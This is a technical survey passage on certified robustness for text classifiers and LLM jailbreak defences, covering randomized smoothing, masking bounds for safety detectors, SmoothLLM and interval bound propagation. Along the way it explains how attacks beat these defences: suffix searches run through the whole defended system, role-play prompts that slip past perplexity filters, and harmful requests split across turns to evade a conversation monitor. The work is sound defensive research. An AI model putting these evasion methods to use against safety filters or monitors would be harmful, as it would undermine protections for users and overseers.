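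Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replaced words at random with related words. Each word has a list of up to 100 possible replacements, and the smoothed classifier returns the label that wins most often across the altered copies. The attacker may swap any or all words for synonyms from a known table. Synonyms have similar lists, so an attacked sentence produces many of the same copies as the original. If $q_i$ is the smallest share of its list that word $i$ has in common with any of its synonyms, no label's share of the vote can change by more than

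$$1-\prod_i q_i .$$

If three words have $q = 0.95$ and the rest have $q = 1$, the shares can move by at most 0.143. The winning label is then certified if it leads the runner-up by more than twice that, or about 29 percentage points. Many words have $q = 1$ because words in a small group of linked synonyms all get the same list.

Longer lists overlap more but distort the text more. Using a simple network, Ye and colleagues certified 65.6% of IMDB film reviews with lists of 20 words, 81.2% with 100 and 65.1% with 1,000. With BERT and lists of 100 words, they certified 87.4%. Ordinary BERT labelled 91% correctly without an attack and 20.1% under one published attack. The certificate covers a classifier, and it holds only if the attacker keeps to the synonym table the defender assumed.

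Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, objected that no defender can impose a synonym table on attackers, who may also misspell words. Their method, RanMASK, hides a random selection of words behind a blank marker and takes a majority vote over many such copies. If a text has $n$ words, each copy shows $s$ of them and the attacker has changed $d$, the chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

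$$\Delta = 1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

Copies that show no changed word are the same for the original and the attacked text, so the correct label can lose at most a share $\Delta$ of the vote, where $\Delta$ is the fraction of copies that show at least one changed word. For a 40-word news item with five words changed and four visible in each copy, $\Delta$ is 0.43. A label with 95% of the vote would keep at least 52%.

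Zeng and colleagues tighten the bound by noting that the correct label can lose only votes it already had. Among the copies that show a changed word, they take the fraction that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack and multiply $\Delta$ by it. They have to estimate this fraction because it depends on which words the attacker picks.

RanMASK certified more than half of the texts in a news collection against any change to five words, and more than half of a set of short film-review sentences against any change to two. Like SAFER, it certifies a classifier, while *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking in the same way to protect models that rank documents.

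### The masking bound for a detector

Chen and colleagues apply smoothing to safety detectors for chatbots. Their version of masking hides each token independently with probability $b$. A detector $f$ gives each masked copy a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful), and the smoothed score is the average over all possible masks. Let $p_A$ be the smoothed score of a clean harmful prompt and $p_{adv}$ its smoothed score after the attacker changes $d$ tokens.

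To compare the two scores, draw one random mask and apply it to both prompts. This gives a copy $z$ of the clean prompt and a copy $z'$ of the attacked one. With probability $b^d$ the mask hides every changed token. Call this event $H$, and write $\mathbf{1}_H$ for a number that is 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise. The copies outside $H$ have a total probability of $1-b^d$ and a score of at most 1 each, so they contribute at most $1-b^d$ to the clean score:

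$$p_A \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[f(z)\,\mathbf{1}_H] + (1-b^d).$$

Within $H$ the two copies are identical, and the detector must give them the same score. Even if the attacker drives every other score to zero,

$$p_{adv} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[f(z')\,\mathbf{1}_H] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[f(z)\,\mathbf{1}_H] \;\ge\; p_A-(1-b^d).$$

The certified radius is the largest $d$ for which this bound stays at or above the score threshold at which the detector flags a prompt. With $p_A = 0.95$ and a threshold of 0.5, a mask that hides 90% of tokens gives a bound of 0.540 for five changes and 0.481 for six, so the radius is 5. If the mask hides only 10%, a single change lowers the bound to 0.05, so the radius is 0.

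| Masking probability $b$ | Tokens visible in a 30-token prompt, on average | Bound after one change | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.85 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 11 |

A wide certificate therefore requires hiding most of the text, even with a better detector. If the clean score is a perfect 1, the bound after one change is $b$, so masking less than half of the tokens gives no certificate at this threshold.

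Computing $p_A$ exactly is impractical because a 30-token prompt has about a billion possible masks. The defender samples some of them and uses a lower confidence limit on $p_A$ instead. If the detector flags 950 of 1,000 masked copies, the limit at 99% confidence is about 0.93, and the radius at $b=0.9$ is still 5. But this takes 1,000 detector calls, compared with 21 for erase-and-check, and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

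Chen and colleagues reach the same bound by a more general route. They look for the worst detector consistent with the measured clean score, which is a version of the knapsack problem of fitting the most value into a limited space. This detector places as much of its score as possible on copies that the attacked prompt can never produce. Since such a detector could exist, nobody can prove a better bound from $p_A$ alone. A better bound would require some knowledge of how the network works inside.

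The same calculation works when the noise replaces tokens with random ones instead of blanks. For the same clean score, random replacement gives a radius at least as large as masking does, provided tokens are not replaced more often than they would be in a completely random text. This advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows, and language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. The clean score may also be lower with random replacement, since random words can mislead a detector, while blanks only remove information.

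### How masking hides the evidence

The table above holds $p_A$ at 0.95 throughout, but a detector that sees three tokens out of 30 will rarely be that certain. Chen and colleagues describe the problem with a number $K$, the smallest number of tokens whose removal would leave nothing harmful in the prompt. A request might need both a harmful action and a target, in which case $K$ is at most 2. The mask hides all $K$ tokens with probability $b^K$, and an accurate detector then has nothing to flag, so

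$$p_A \le 1-b^K .$$

With $K=2$ and $b=0.9$, the clean score is at most 0.19. A score of 0.95, as in the example, would require $K$ to be at least 29, so the prompt would have to express its harmful meaning many times over.

Combining the two inequalities shows that a radius of $d$ at threshold $\tau$ requires $b^d-b^K\ge\tau$. At a threshold of 0.5, certifying even one changed token requires $K$ to be at least 5, whatever the masking probability. Chen and colleagues annotated 50 requests from AdvBench, a common collection of harmful prompts, and their estimates of $K$ average about 3. An accurate detector with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore get no certificate for a typical request in that set, however good the sampling.

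They use a much lower threshold, 0.000046, which they calibrated on harmless prompts. In the worked example, this would raise the radius from 0 to 1 at $b=0.1$ and from 5 to 28 at $b=0.9$. The radii they measured on real detectors depend heavily on this threshold. It is so low that a prompt is flagged if the detector flags even a tiny fraction of its masked copies, so the certificate is useful only if the detector almost never flags harmless prompts, even with parts masked.

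A detector can exceed the limit set by $K$ if it keeps flagging prompts that no longer contain anything harmful. Its certificate would be valid but guarantee a wrong verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise that depends on the prompt's content might work better than hiding every token with equal probability, but they know of no tractable way to certify it tightly.

### Filling the blanks with synonyms

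*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the text readable by filling in the words it hides. A language model first ranks the input's words by importance and discards the lowest-ranked. The method then replaces a random share of the remaining words with similar ones, drawn mainly from WordNet, a database of synonyms. It makes 1,000 such copies, groups them by meaning and keeps only the largest group, to exclude bad substitutions. A language model answers each remaining copy, and the method returns the most common answer.

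The certificate has the same form as RanMASK's. Changing up to $d$ words shifts any answer's share of the vote by at most $\gamma\Delta$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how often a visible change alters the answer. An answer is certified if it leads the runner-up by more than $2\gamma\Delta$. Using ChatGPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues certified an average of 1.58 changed words on film-review sentences, 3.51 on news items and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. RanMASK's averages on the same shortened inputs were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. Although a chatbot produces the answers, these certificates cover only a classifier's label or a final number, not free text.

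The proof requires $\gamma$ to describe the worst case, but Wang and colleagues approximate it by the winning answer's share of the vote. They assume that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a changed word is shown. Attackers pick words because they influence the answer, so this assumption is weakest for attacked inputs. The numerical effect can be modest. For an answer with 90% of a two-way vote, the approximation raises the largest permitted $\Delta$ from 0.40 to 0.44.

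A more serious problem is that the proof requires the replacement words to depend only on the visible words. Then, if the mask hides every changed word, the original and the attacked text produce identical copies. But if the program looks up synonyms of the hidden word, "kind" and "cruel" lead to different replacements, and the copies no longer match. Counting only the largest group of copies adds another dependence on the input, which the proof for the full set of copies doesn't cover.

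The radius also applies to the shortened text. Changing one word of the full input could alter the ranking and so replace several words in the shortened version. An average radius of 3.51 words for news items therefore doesn't mean that an attacker can change three words of the original article without effect.

### From detectors to replies

In principle, the masking bound can also cover the model's reply, which matters more to the user than the detector's robustness. Chen and colleagues define $f$ as 1 if a judge finds the model's reply to a masked copy safe, and 0 otherwise. The smoothed score is then the probability that a reply to a random copy is judged safe, and the same formula bounds how far an attacker can lower it. They consider this difficult in practice and certify only detectors. The method would also need an accurate judge and a model that can write something useful from a prompt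 with most of its words missing.

They also describe the narrower goal of certifying that the model won't begin its reply with "sure", the opening that many automated attacks aim for. An attack that aims for a different opening can succeed even while this certificate holds.

*SmoothLLM* does make a claim about generated text. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed that changing a tenth of the characters in a GCG suffix could cut the attack success rate below 1%. Their defence makes $N$ copies of the incoming prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which replies are jailbreaks. If more than half are jailbreaks, the defence returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns one of the other replies.

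When the defence randomly swapped characters in each copy of the prompt, using more than six copies reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on Vicuna and Llama 2. With two copies and 10% of characters swapped, the rate on Vicuna fell from 98% to 13.9%. The changes also hurt performance on ordinary prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

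The guarantee assumes what Robey and colleagues call $k$-instability, meaning that an attack works as long as fewer than $k$ characters of its suffix have changed and always fails once $k$ or more have. The probability that a copy is safe is then the probability that the random changes alter at least $k$ characters of the suffix. The probability that the vote is safe can be calculated from the probability for one copy.

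Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna weaken as characters change. The success rate fell steadily but did not drop to zero at any particular point. For one kind of change on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013,$$

which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once $k$ or more characters have changed. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives back the original assumption. If $X$ is the number of changes that land in the suffix, the probability $\alpha$ that one copy is safe and the probability that the defence returns a safe reply satisfy

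$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\Pr[X\ge k], \qquad \Pr[\text{safe reply}] = \sum_{j=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j},$$

where $j$ is the number of copies that draw a jailbroken reply.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants at least 95% protection and accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$, for which the curve gives $k=6$. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 of them. On average, about ten of the changes fall in the suffix, and at least six do in 97.8% of copies, so $\alpha$ is at least 0.929. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, for which the formula gives more than 99.99% protection, but two copies would already give 99.5%.

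Figures this high depend on failures being spread evenly across suffixes. The definition of $\varepsilon$ concerns repeated random changes to one suffix, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from a success rate over many suffixes. Suppose that 5% of suffixes still work after any change and the other 95% always fail after six changes. The average success rate is still 5%, but an attack that uses one of the resistant suffixes wins every vote, so protection stays at about 95% however many copies the defence makes.

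The larger limitation is that neither version of the guarantee covers every input in a fixed set $S(x)$. Both guarantee only that the defence stops sufficiently fragile attacks, and experiments must show whether an attack is fragile enough. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured $\varepsilon$ on GCG and PAIR, and they assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the randomly changed copies. PAIR's readable prompts need a larger $k$ than GCG's for the same $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ has to be measured again for each new attack.

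Robey and colleagues suggested using paraphrases instead of random characters, since a paraphrase leaves an ordinary request intact. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) develops this idea by voting over rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning, and it trains a component to choose among kinds of rewriting. In tests on three models and three attacks, the method balanced robustness and usefulness better than the defences it was compared with. Turning this result into a certificate would require proving how much the rewrites of an attacked prompt overlap with those of the original, and the number of changed tokens doesn't determine that overlap.

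## Attacks and certificates applied to the same defences

Most defences have been attacked or certified, but not both. Chen and colleagues did both for three kinds of randomised defence, attacking language models behind each one and computing certificates for safety detectors that use the same kinds of noise. They also attacked four deterministic defences, for which they had no certificate.

### A white-box attack on seven defences

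The I²-GCG attack appends a 20-token suffix to each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. It passes every candidate suffix through the whole defended system, including any filter, and scores the final output, rather than optimising the suffix for the bare model. It also ensures that the model receives exactly the same tokens in the test as in the search, and starts each search from the suffix found for the previous request.

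One of the four deterministic defences is a filter that blocks improbable text. The other three add text to the prompt: examples of refusals, a reminder to behave responsibly, or an optimised safety instruction called PAT. Two of the randomised defences alter each token with a probability of 25%, either by masking it or replacing it with a random one, and another model repairs the text before it reaches the target. The third, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. The table gives the percentage of attacked requests that each model still refused.

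| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Examples of refusals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety reminder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Random masking | 86 | 88 | 80 |
| Random replacement | 82 | 86 | 82 |
| SmoothLLM | 62 | 68 | 64 |

The zeros depend on implementing the attack carefully. On Llama-3-8B with the filter, a 100-step search succeeded on 88% of requests. Success fell to 8% when the search ignored the filter, and to 9% when the tokens could differ between search and test. A developer who made either mistake would have reported robustness above 90%. With up to 500 steps, the full attack succeeded on 99% of requests.

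The attacker's access to the defence matters as much. Suffixes optimised for the undefended Llama-2 model all failed once it had the safety reminder, but suffixes optimised for the complete system all succeeded. A company can therefore learn little from the zeros about attackers who can't copy its system.

Chen and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list. A harmless reply without such a phrase counts as a successful attack, so some of the zeros may be slightly too low.

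### Randomness that obstructs the search

Chen and colleagues do not believe that the randomised defences are 62% to 88% robust. At each step, their search compares 512 candidate suffixes, each differing from the current one by a single token. With a randomised defence, each candidate's score also depends on which tokens the noise changed, so a better suffix can easily score worse. The search had not converged reliably even after 1,000 steps.

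Removing this noise would take many trials. Suppose one replacement raises a suffix's chance of success from 10% to 12%, and each trial shows only whether the attack succeeded. The search would need roughly 2,000 trials of each suffix to separate the two rates by two standard errors, or about a million trials per step with 512 candidates. Athalye and colleagues had defeated randomised image defences by averaging over many draws, but on images they could combine averaging with an accurate gradient.

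As evidence that failures exist, Chen and colleagues report that their detector with random masking labelled a dangerous question safe when the question ended with a simple suffix asking the model not to answer. However, the table reports refusals by the target model, and an attacker who asks for a refusal will probably get one. So although the example is good evidence that the detector is weak, it does little to show that the 80% to 88% for masking is too high.

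A different attack in the same study, which needs no search, gives better evidence. It places example exchanges before the request, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Vicuna refused 66% of these prompts with no defence, 30% with random masking and 16% with random replacement. Llama-3's refusals fell from 86% to 69% with masking and 73% with replacement. The defences made both models easier to attack, although Llama-2 still refused everything. The examples add far more text than a 20-token suffix, so these results do not lower the bound in the table. But they show that a failed suffix search can be a very poor guide to robustness against other attacks.

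### Certificates close to the semantic limit

Chen and colleagues built their detectors by instructing ordinary language models to label requests safe or unsafe. For the main certificates, they altered each token with 10% probability, had another model repair the text, and passed the result to the detector. They ran a million altered copies of each of the 50 requests and computed each certificate from a 99% lower confidence limit on the clean score. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 processors.

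The GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens with random replacement and 2.00 with random masking. With random masking, the average was 1.82 for Llama-3-8B and 1.00 for Vicuna-7B. A certified radius of 2 covers replacing any two tokens in a request, but not inserting or deleting any.

A radius of two tokens sounds very small, but a much larger one would be wrong for these requests. Let $K$ again be the smallest number of tokens whose removal leaves nothing harmful in a request. An attacker who replaces those tokens with harmless ones has produced a harmless request, and a correct detector should accept it. Its radius can therefore be at most

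$$K-1.$$

Chen and colleagues estimated $K$ for each request themselves, without a second independent set of estimates. The resulting limit averages 2.12, and the GPT-4o certificate almost reaches it.

One detector, Llama-3, exceeded the limit. Its average radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76 when GPT-4o, rather than the usual smaller model, repaired the masked text. GPT-4o can restore a harmful request by guessing the missing words from context, even after someone has removed the harmful part, so some of the larger radius guarantees detection of prompts that are no longer harmful.

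The semantic limit is less restrictive for longer prompts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the average limit rose to 14.60 because an attacker would have to change every copy. But with 10% masking, the Llama-3 detector's average radius rose only to 3.88, close to a ceiling on the certificate that does not depend on meaning.

### The detection threshold and the ceiling it creates

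To set the threshold $\tau$ of 0.000046 at which the smoothed detector flags a prompt, Chen and colleagues took harmless questions from MT-Bench and made 100,000 noisy copies of each. If the detector flags none of those copies, the true rate for that question is below

$$1-0.01^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.000046$$

with 99% confidence. A prompt is therefore harmful, by this rule, if the detector flags as few as one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. Chen and colleagues used the same questions to choose the threshold and to check it, so they have no independent estimate of false alarms.

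Solving the masking bound from the previous section for the number of changed tokens gives

$$d \;\le\; \frac{\log(1-p_A+\tau)}{\log b},$$

where $p_A$ is the clean score and $b$ the masking probability. The best possible result is for the detector to flag all million copies. The lower confidence limit on $p_A$ is then $0.01^{1/1{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.0000046 below 1. With $b = 0.1$,

$$d \;\le\; \frac{\log(0.0000046+0.000046)}{\log 0.1} \approx 4.3,$$

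so no certified radius can exceed 4. More copies would not help, because even a clean score of exactly 1 gives 4.34.

Chen and colleagues recalculated the radii at higher thresholds for three detectors, based on Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4o. The last column applies the formula to a detector that flags every one of a million masked copies.

| Threshold | Average radius, masking | Average radius, replacement | Highest possible radius, masking |
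|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.1, every radius is zero. One changed token stays visible in 90% of masked copies, so at most the other 10% can count towards the certificate. The detector would have to flag every possible copy to reach 0.1, and a finite sample can't prove that it does.

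The low threshold also means the detector takes a lot of compute to run. If an attacker has pushed a prompt's score down to 0.000046, a defender needs about 100,000 noisy copies for a 99% chance that the detector flags at least one. With 1,000 copies, the chance is under 5%.

A higher masking probability raises the maximum radius but hides more of the request. At 25% masking the maximum is 7, and requests repeated five times had an average radius of 6.84. The Llama-3 detector's average radius for requests that appeared only once fell from 1.82 at 10% masking to 1.44 at 25% and 0.12 at 90%.

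### What the suffix certificate covers

Chen and colleagues also certified the Llama-3 detector in a setting designed for suffixes. They appended 20 copies of a padding string to each request and applied noise to everything after the first ten tokens. With 25% noise, the average radius was 6.41 for random replacement and 6.57 for masking, close to the maximum possible value of 7.

These figures count replaced tokens within the noisy region, so they do not mean that the detector withstands any suffix of six tokens. They are higher than the earlier radii partly because the detector always receives the start of the request, which probably contains much of its harmful meaning.

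With masking, the average radius rises to 12.35 at 50% noise. At 100% it becomes infinite because the detector receives only the first ten tokens of the message. Nothing an attacker writes after those tokens can affect the result, but a harmless user also cannot correct a false alarm by adding context.

### An audit with rephrased requests

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences against attacks with no suffix to remove. They assembled 100 jailbreak prompts, taking most of the material from more than 40 public sources and writing some prompts themselves. The prompts are fluent text that presents a harmful request as role-play, a hypothetical scenario or a reworded instruction. Pratap and colleagues ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the condition each defence relies on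 and the results they expected if the prompts violated it. Llama Guard 3 graded the replies, and three people checked some of its verdicts.

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts even when no defence was applied. The table gives attack success rates for the other two and the average for all six.

| Defence | Condition it relies on | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
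| None | | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | A few changed characters break the attack | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | Erasing a suffix leaves a request that the filter flags | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking and refilling words removes the attack | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewriting the prompt breaks the attack | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are improbable text | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

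No defence lowered the average by more than 2.7 percentage points. The perplexity filter detected none of the prompts at any of five thresholds, because they are ordinary English. SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters in each copy of a prompt, but a role-play story remains readable, so most copies in the vote still contain the attack.

Erase-and-check had the same success rate whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Its certificate doesn't cover requests that the filter misses in the first place. Kumar and colleagues measured a 92% detection rate on plainly worded requests, which may not hold for disguised ones.

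Self-Denoised Smoothing masks 30% of the words and asks the target model to fill them in. Pratap and colleagues argue that the most natural way to complete a role-play prompt is to restore the role-play. The same ability to restore masked text gave GPT-4o its large certified radius. Restoring a harmful request helps when the text goes to a detector, but can restore the attack when the text goes to a model that will answer the request.

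Pratap and colleagues stress that defences can make attacks more successful, because success rates rose in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence. The largest rise was 14 points, for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM (p ≈ 0.03). However, they did not correct for making 30 comparisons, and one or two of those would probably reach that level by chance. Some of the other increases are hard to attribute to the defences. Erase-and-check, as published, can only block a prompt, yet adding it to DeepSeek-R1 raised the measured success rate from 0% to 11%, which suggests that something else differed between the runs. The study is better evidence that these defences did little against such prompts than that they made the models more vulnerable.

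The sixth defence watches whole conversations. Pratap and colleagues gave each turn $i$ a harmfulness score $\ell_i$ and kept a running total,

$$G_i=\max(0,\,G_{i-1}+\ell_i),$$

which raises an alarm when it passes a set level. A theorem shows that this rule detects a change as fast as possible for a given rate of false alarms, provided that the scores are positive on average once an attack begins. Pratap and colleagues split harmful requests over four turns, each of which looked innocent by itself. Of 6,000 conversations, 42% ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of those and in 15% of the others, so its alarms carried almost no information. Pratap and colleagues added this stopping rule to a published monitor that doesn't specify one. They report no results for the same conversations without the monitor, so the 42% doesn't show whether it helped.

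Pratap and colleagues did not adapt any of the prompts to a particular defence. The audit also left out over-refusal, except for the monitor's false alarms.

### Which disagreements are contradictions

An attack contradicts a certificate only if it succeeds against the certified system, within the certified set, by the same test of success. Chen and colleagues point out that their results don't meet these conditions. Their attack changes 20 tokens and is scored by the target model's refusals. Their certificates concern a detector's verdict and cover at most seven changed tokens at the same noise level. Even if the systems were identical, the certificates would give a lower bound of zero for 20-token suffixes. The attack gives an upper bound of at least 80% for masking or replacement, so the true figure could be almost anything below that.

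The audit doesn't contradict a certificate either, because its prompts fall outside the sets and conditions specified in the guarantees, and the optimality theorem for the monitor doesn't apply when the scores fail to rise. The results are still a reason to reject the threat model for a chatbot whose users can write whatever they like.

A more serious problem with SmoothLLM's original guarantee is that its assumption of $k$-instability fails even for the GCG suffixes it was meant to cover. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also found that whether a suffix still worked depended on where the changes fell. Their fitted curves for Llama 2 give an attack success rate of about 2% after ten scattered changes and 10% after ten consecutive ones, since a single block can miss the characters that matter. The theorem is still valid when its assumption holds, but it doesn't cover suffixes that still work after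 $k$ or more changes. Erase-and-check doesn't assume that suffixes are fragile.

A true contradiction would be a request with a certified radius of 2 whose smoothed score falls below the threshold after an attacker replaces two tokens. Sampling could cause a few such cases even if the proof is correct, because each certificate has up to a 1% chance of being wrong. Over 50 requests, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 0.5. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Pratap and colleagues report such a case, but neither study searched for one inside a certified radius.

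## Training methods that aim at provable guarantees

Certificates for ordinary models tend to be weak, because ordinary training doesn't push a network towards behaviour that a proof can cover. Developers can include the proof's bound in the training loss, so that training tightens it. If they plan to certify the model by smoothing, they can instead train it on noisy inputs, so that it answers correctly on more of the noisy copies that smoothing uses. Researchers have also proved theorems about adversarial training itself, but only for very simple models.

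### Interval bounds as a training loss

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) considered an attacker who may replace every word of a film review with one of up to eight similar words. The median review then has $10^{31}$ permitted versions. Interval bound propagation covers them all at once by tracking ranges. For each word, it records the lowest and highest value of each embedding coordinate across all permitted replacements. It then calculates the range of values each neuron could take, layer by layer. If the final range lies entirely on the correct side of the decision threshold, no combination of replacements can change the label.

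For a neuron that computes $z = a\cdot x + b$ from inputs between $l$ and $u$, the range is

$$[\mu - r,\ \mu + r], \qquad \mu = a\cdot\frac{l+u}{2} + b, \qquad r = |a|\cdot\frac{u-l}{2}.$$

Suppose a word has three permitted versions with the embeddings $(0.2, -0.1)$, $(0.4, 0.1)$ and $(0.6, 0.3)$. The box runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first coordinate and from −0.1 to 0.3 in the second. For the neuron $z_1 = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5$, the formula gives $\mu = 1$ and $r = 1$, so the computed range is 0 to 2. The neuron's values for the three versions are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The computed range is five times as wide as the actual one because the box includes points, such as the corner $(0.6, -0.1)$, that don't correspond to any permitted version.

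The next layer makes this worse. Let a second neuron compute $z_2 = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.3$, which is always 0.2 below $z_1$ and ranges from −0.2 to 1.8. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, so it gives $z_1 - z_2$ a range of −1.8 to 2.2. If a positive difference means a positive review, the model is right on all three words, but the proof fails because the computed range includes negative values.

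Training can narrow these ranges. Jia and colleagues minimised

$$(1-\kappa)\,L + \kappa\,L_{\text{upper}},$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{upper}}$ is the highest loss consistent with the final ranges, and $\kappa$ sets the balance. Unlike the loss found by an attack search, $L_{\text{upper}}$ can never fall below the true worst case, so a low enough value is a proof. A worst-case objective doesn't always have this property. In WARDEN, for example, Zhang and colleagues still obtain each example's loss from an attack search, so a low value proves nothing about inputs that the search missed.

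The table shows results for a small convolutional network, which looks at a few neighbouring words at a time, on 1,000 reviews. The attack is an evolutionary search.

| Training | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered copies | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| On the interval bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robustness of the last network therefore lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, an unusually narrow gap. The network classified 81% of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 89% after ordinary training. Computing the 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

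Much of the gain came from letting training transform the word vectors before the boxes were drawn, so that similar words could move into a compact box. Without this step, Jia and colleagues couldn't certify more than 52.2% of the reviews in their development set. They also considered giving all linked synonyms one shared embedding, which would guarantee that swapping them had no effect. But chains of near-synonyms would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

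### A case where the true robustness is known

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limited the attacker to a few typing errors, each replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard. A box around each character would allow errors everywhere at once. For up to three errors, they instead took every text with a single error and moved its embeddings three times as far from the original. A text with three errors is the average of three such points. The region spanned by these points and the original therefore contains every permitted text, and it has few enough corners to pass through the first layer one by one.

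Film-review sentences are short enough that Huang and colleagues could also check every permitted text, up to 1.4 million per sentence. The table compares this exhaustive check with HotFlip, the gradient-guided attack they used to test the models and for adversarial training.

| Training | Unaltered text | HotFlip | Every permitted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With randomly altered copies | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
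| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| On the interval bound | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

HotFlip overestimated the robustness of the adversarially trained model by 49 percentage points. A developer who tested only with HotFlip would have preferred this model to the one trained on the bound, which was nearly three times as robust.

The advantage of training on the bound depends on how many versions of a sentence the attacker can use. When the attacker could replace up to three words with synonyms, no sentence had more than 5,136 permitted versions. Adversarial training then reached 74.6% under the full check, compared with 76.5% for training on the bound. Training on the bound adds little when a search can cover a small set fairly well, but the sets relevant to chatbots are far larger than either of these.

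### Why the intervals fail on large models

Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks and expected the bounds to loosen as layers are added. If each layer doubled the width of the computed range relative to the true one, the computed range would be about four billion times too wide after 32 layers. Jia and colleagues saw milder loosening in an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and so has a long chain of computation. They certified 63.0% of reviews with it, 11 percentage points fewer than with the convolutional network.

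Interval bounds can also be computed for attention, the component with which language models combine information from different words. Jia and colleagues derived the formulas and certified 72.4% of cases for a small attention network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It is harder to keep the intervals narrow through dozens of layers while keeping the network accurate. Even their convolutional network fit only 86% of its own training reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. They left open whether the method could give useful bounds for systems that generate text, such as machine translation systems. The proofs cover only word replacements, not insertions or deletions.

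### Training for the smoothed vote

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. The certified radius depends on $p_A$, the model's average score on noisy copies of the input. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, point out that a smoothed model's expected performance is, by definition, that of the original model on perturbed inputs, so smoothing can't make up for poor performance on those inputs. Their method corrects the average shift that perturbations cause in a model's outputs. Its guarantees cover random changes such as typing errors, but not changes chosen by an attacker.

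In computer vision, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training. Its attack searches for a change to the image that harms the smoothed classifier's averaged answer over many noisy copies. Training on these attacks gave larger certified robustness on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 than any earlier provable method. If the attack misses the worst change, the trained classifier may have a narrower majority among the noisy copies and get a smaller certificate, but the certificate is still valid because the proof doesn't depend on the attack.

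Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, applied the idea of training on noise to Llama-3-8B. For each training prompt, they hide a random share of the user's tokens and minimise

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the prompt with the hidden tokens and $y$ is the correct safety label or refusal. To hide a token, they block later tokens from attending to it, which leaves the positions of the others unchanged. In use, the model judges many such copies and the majority decides.

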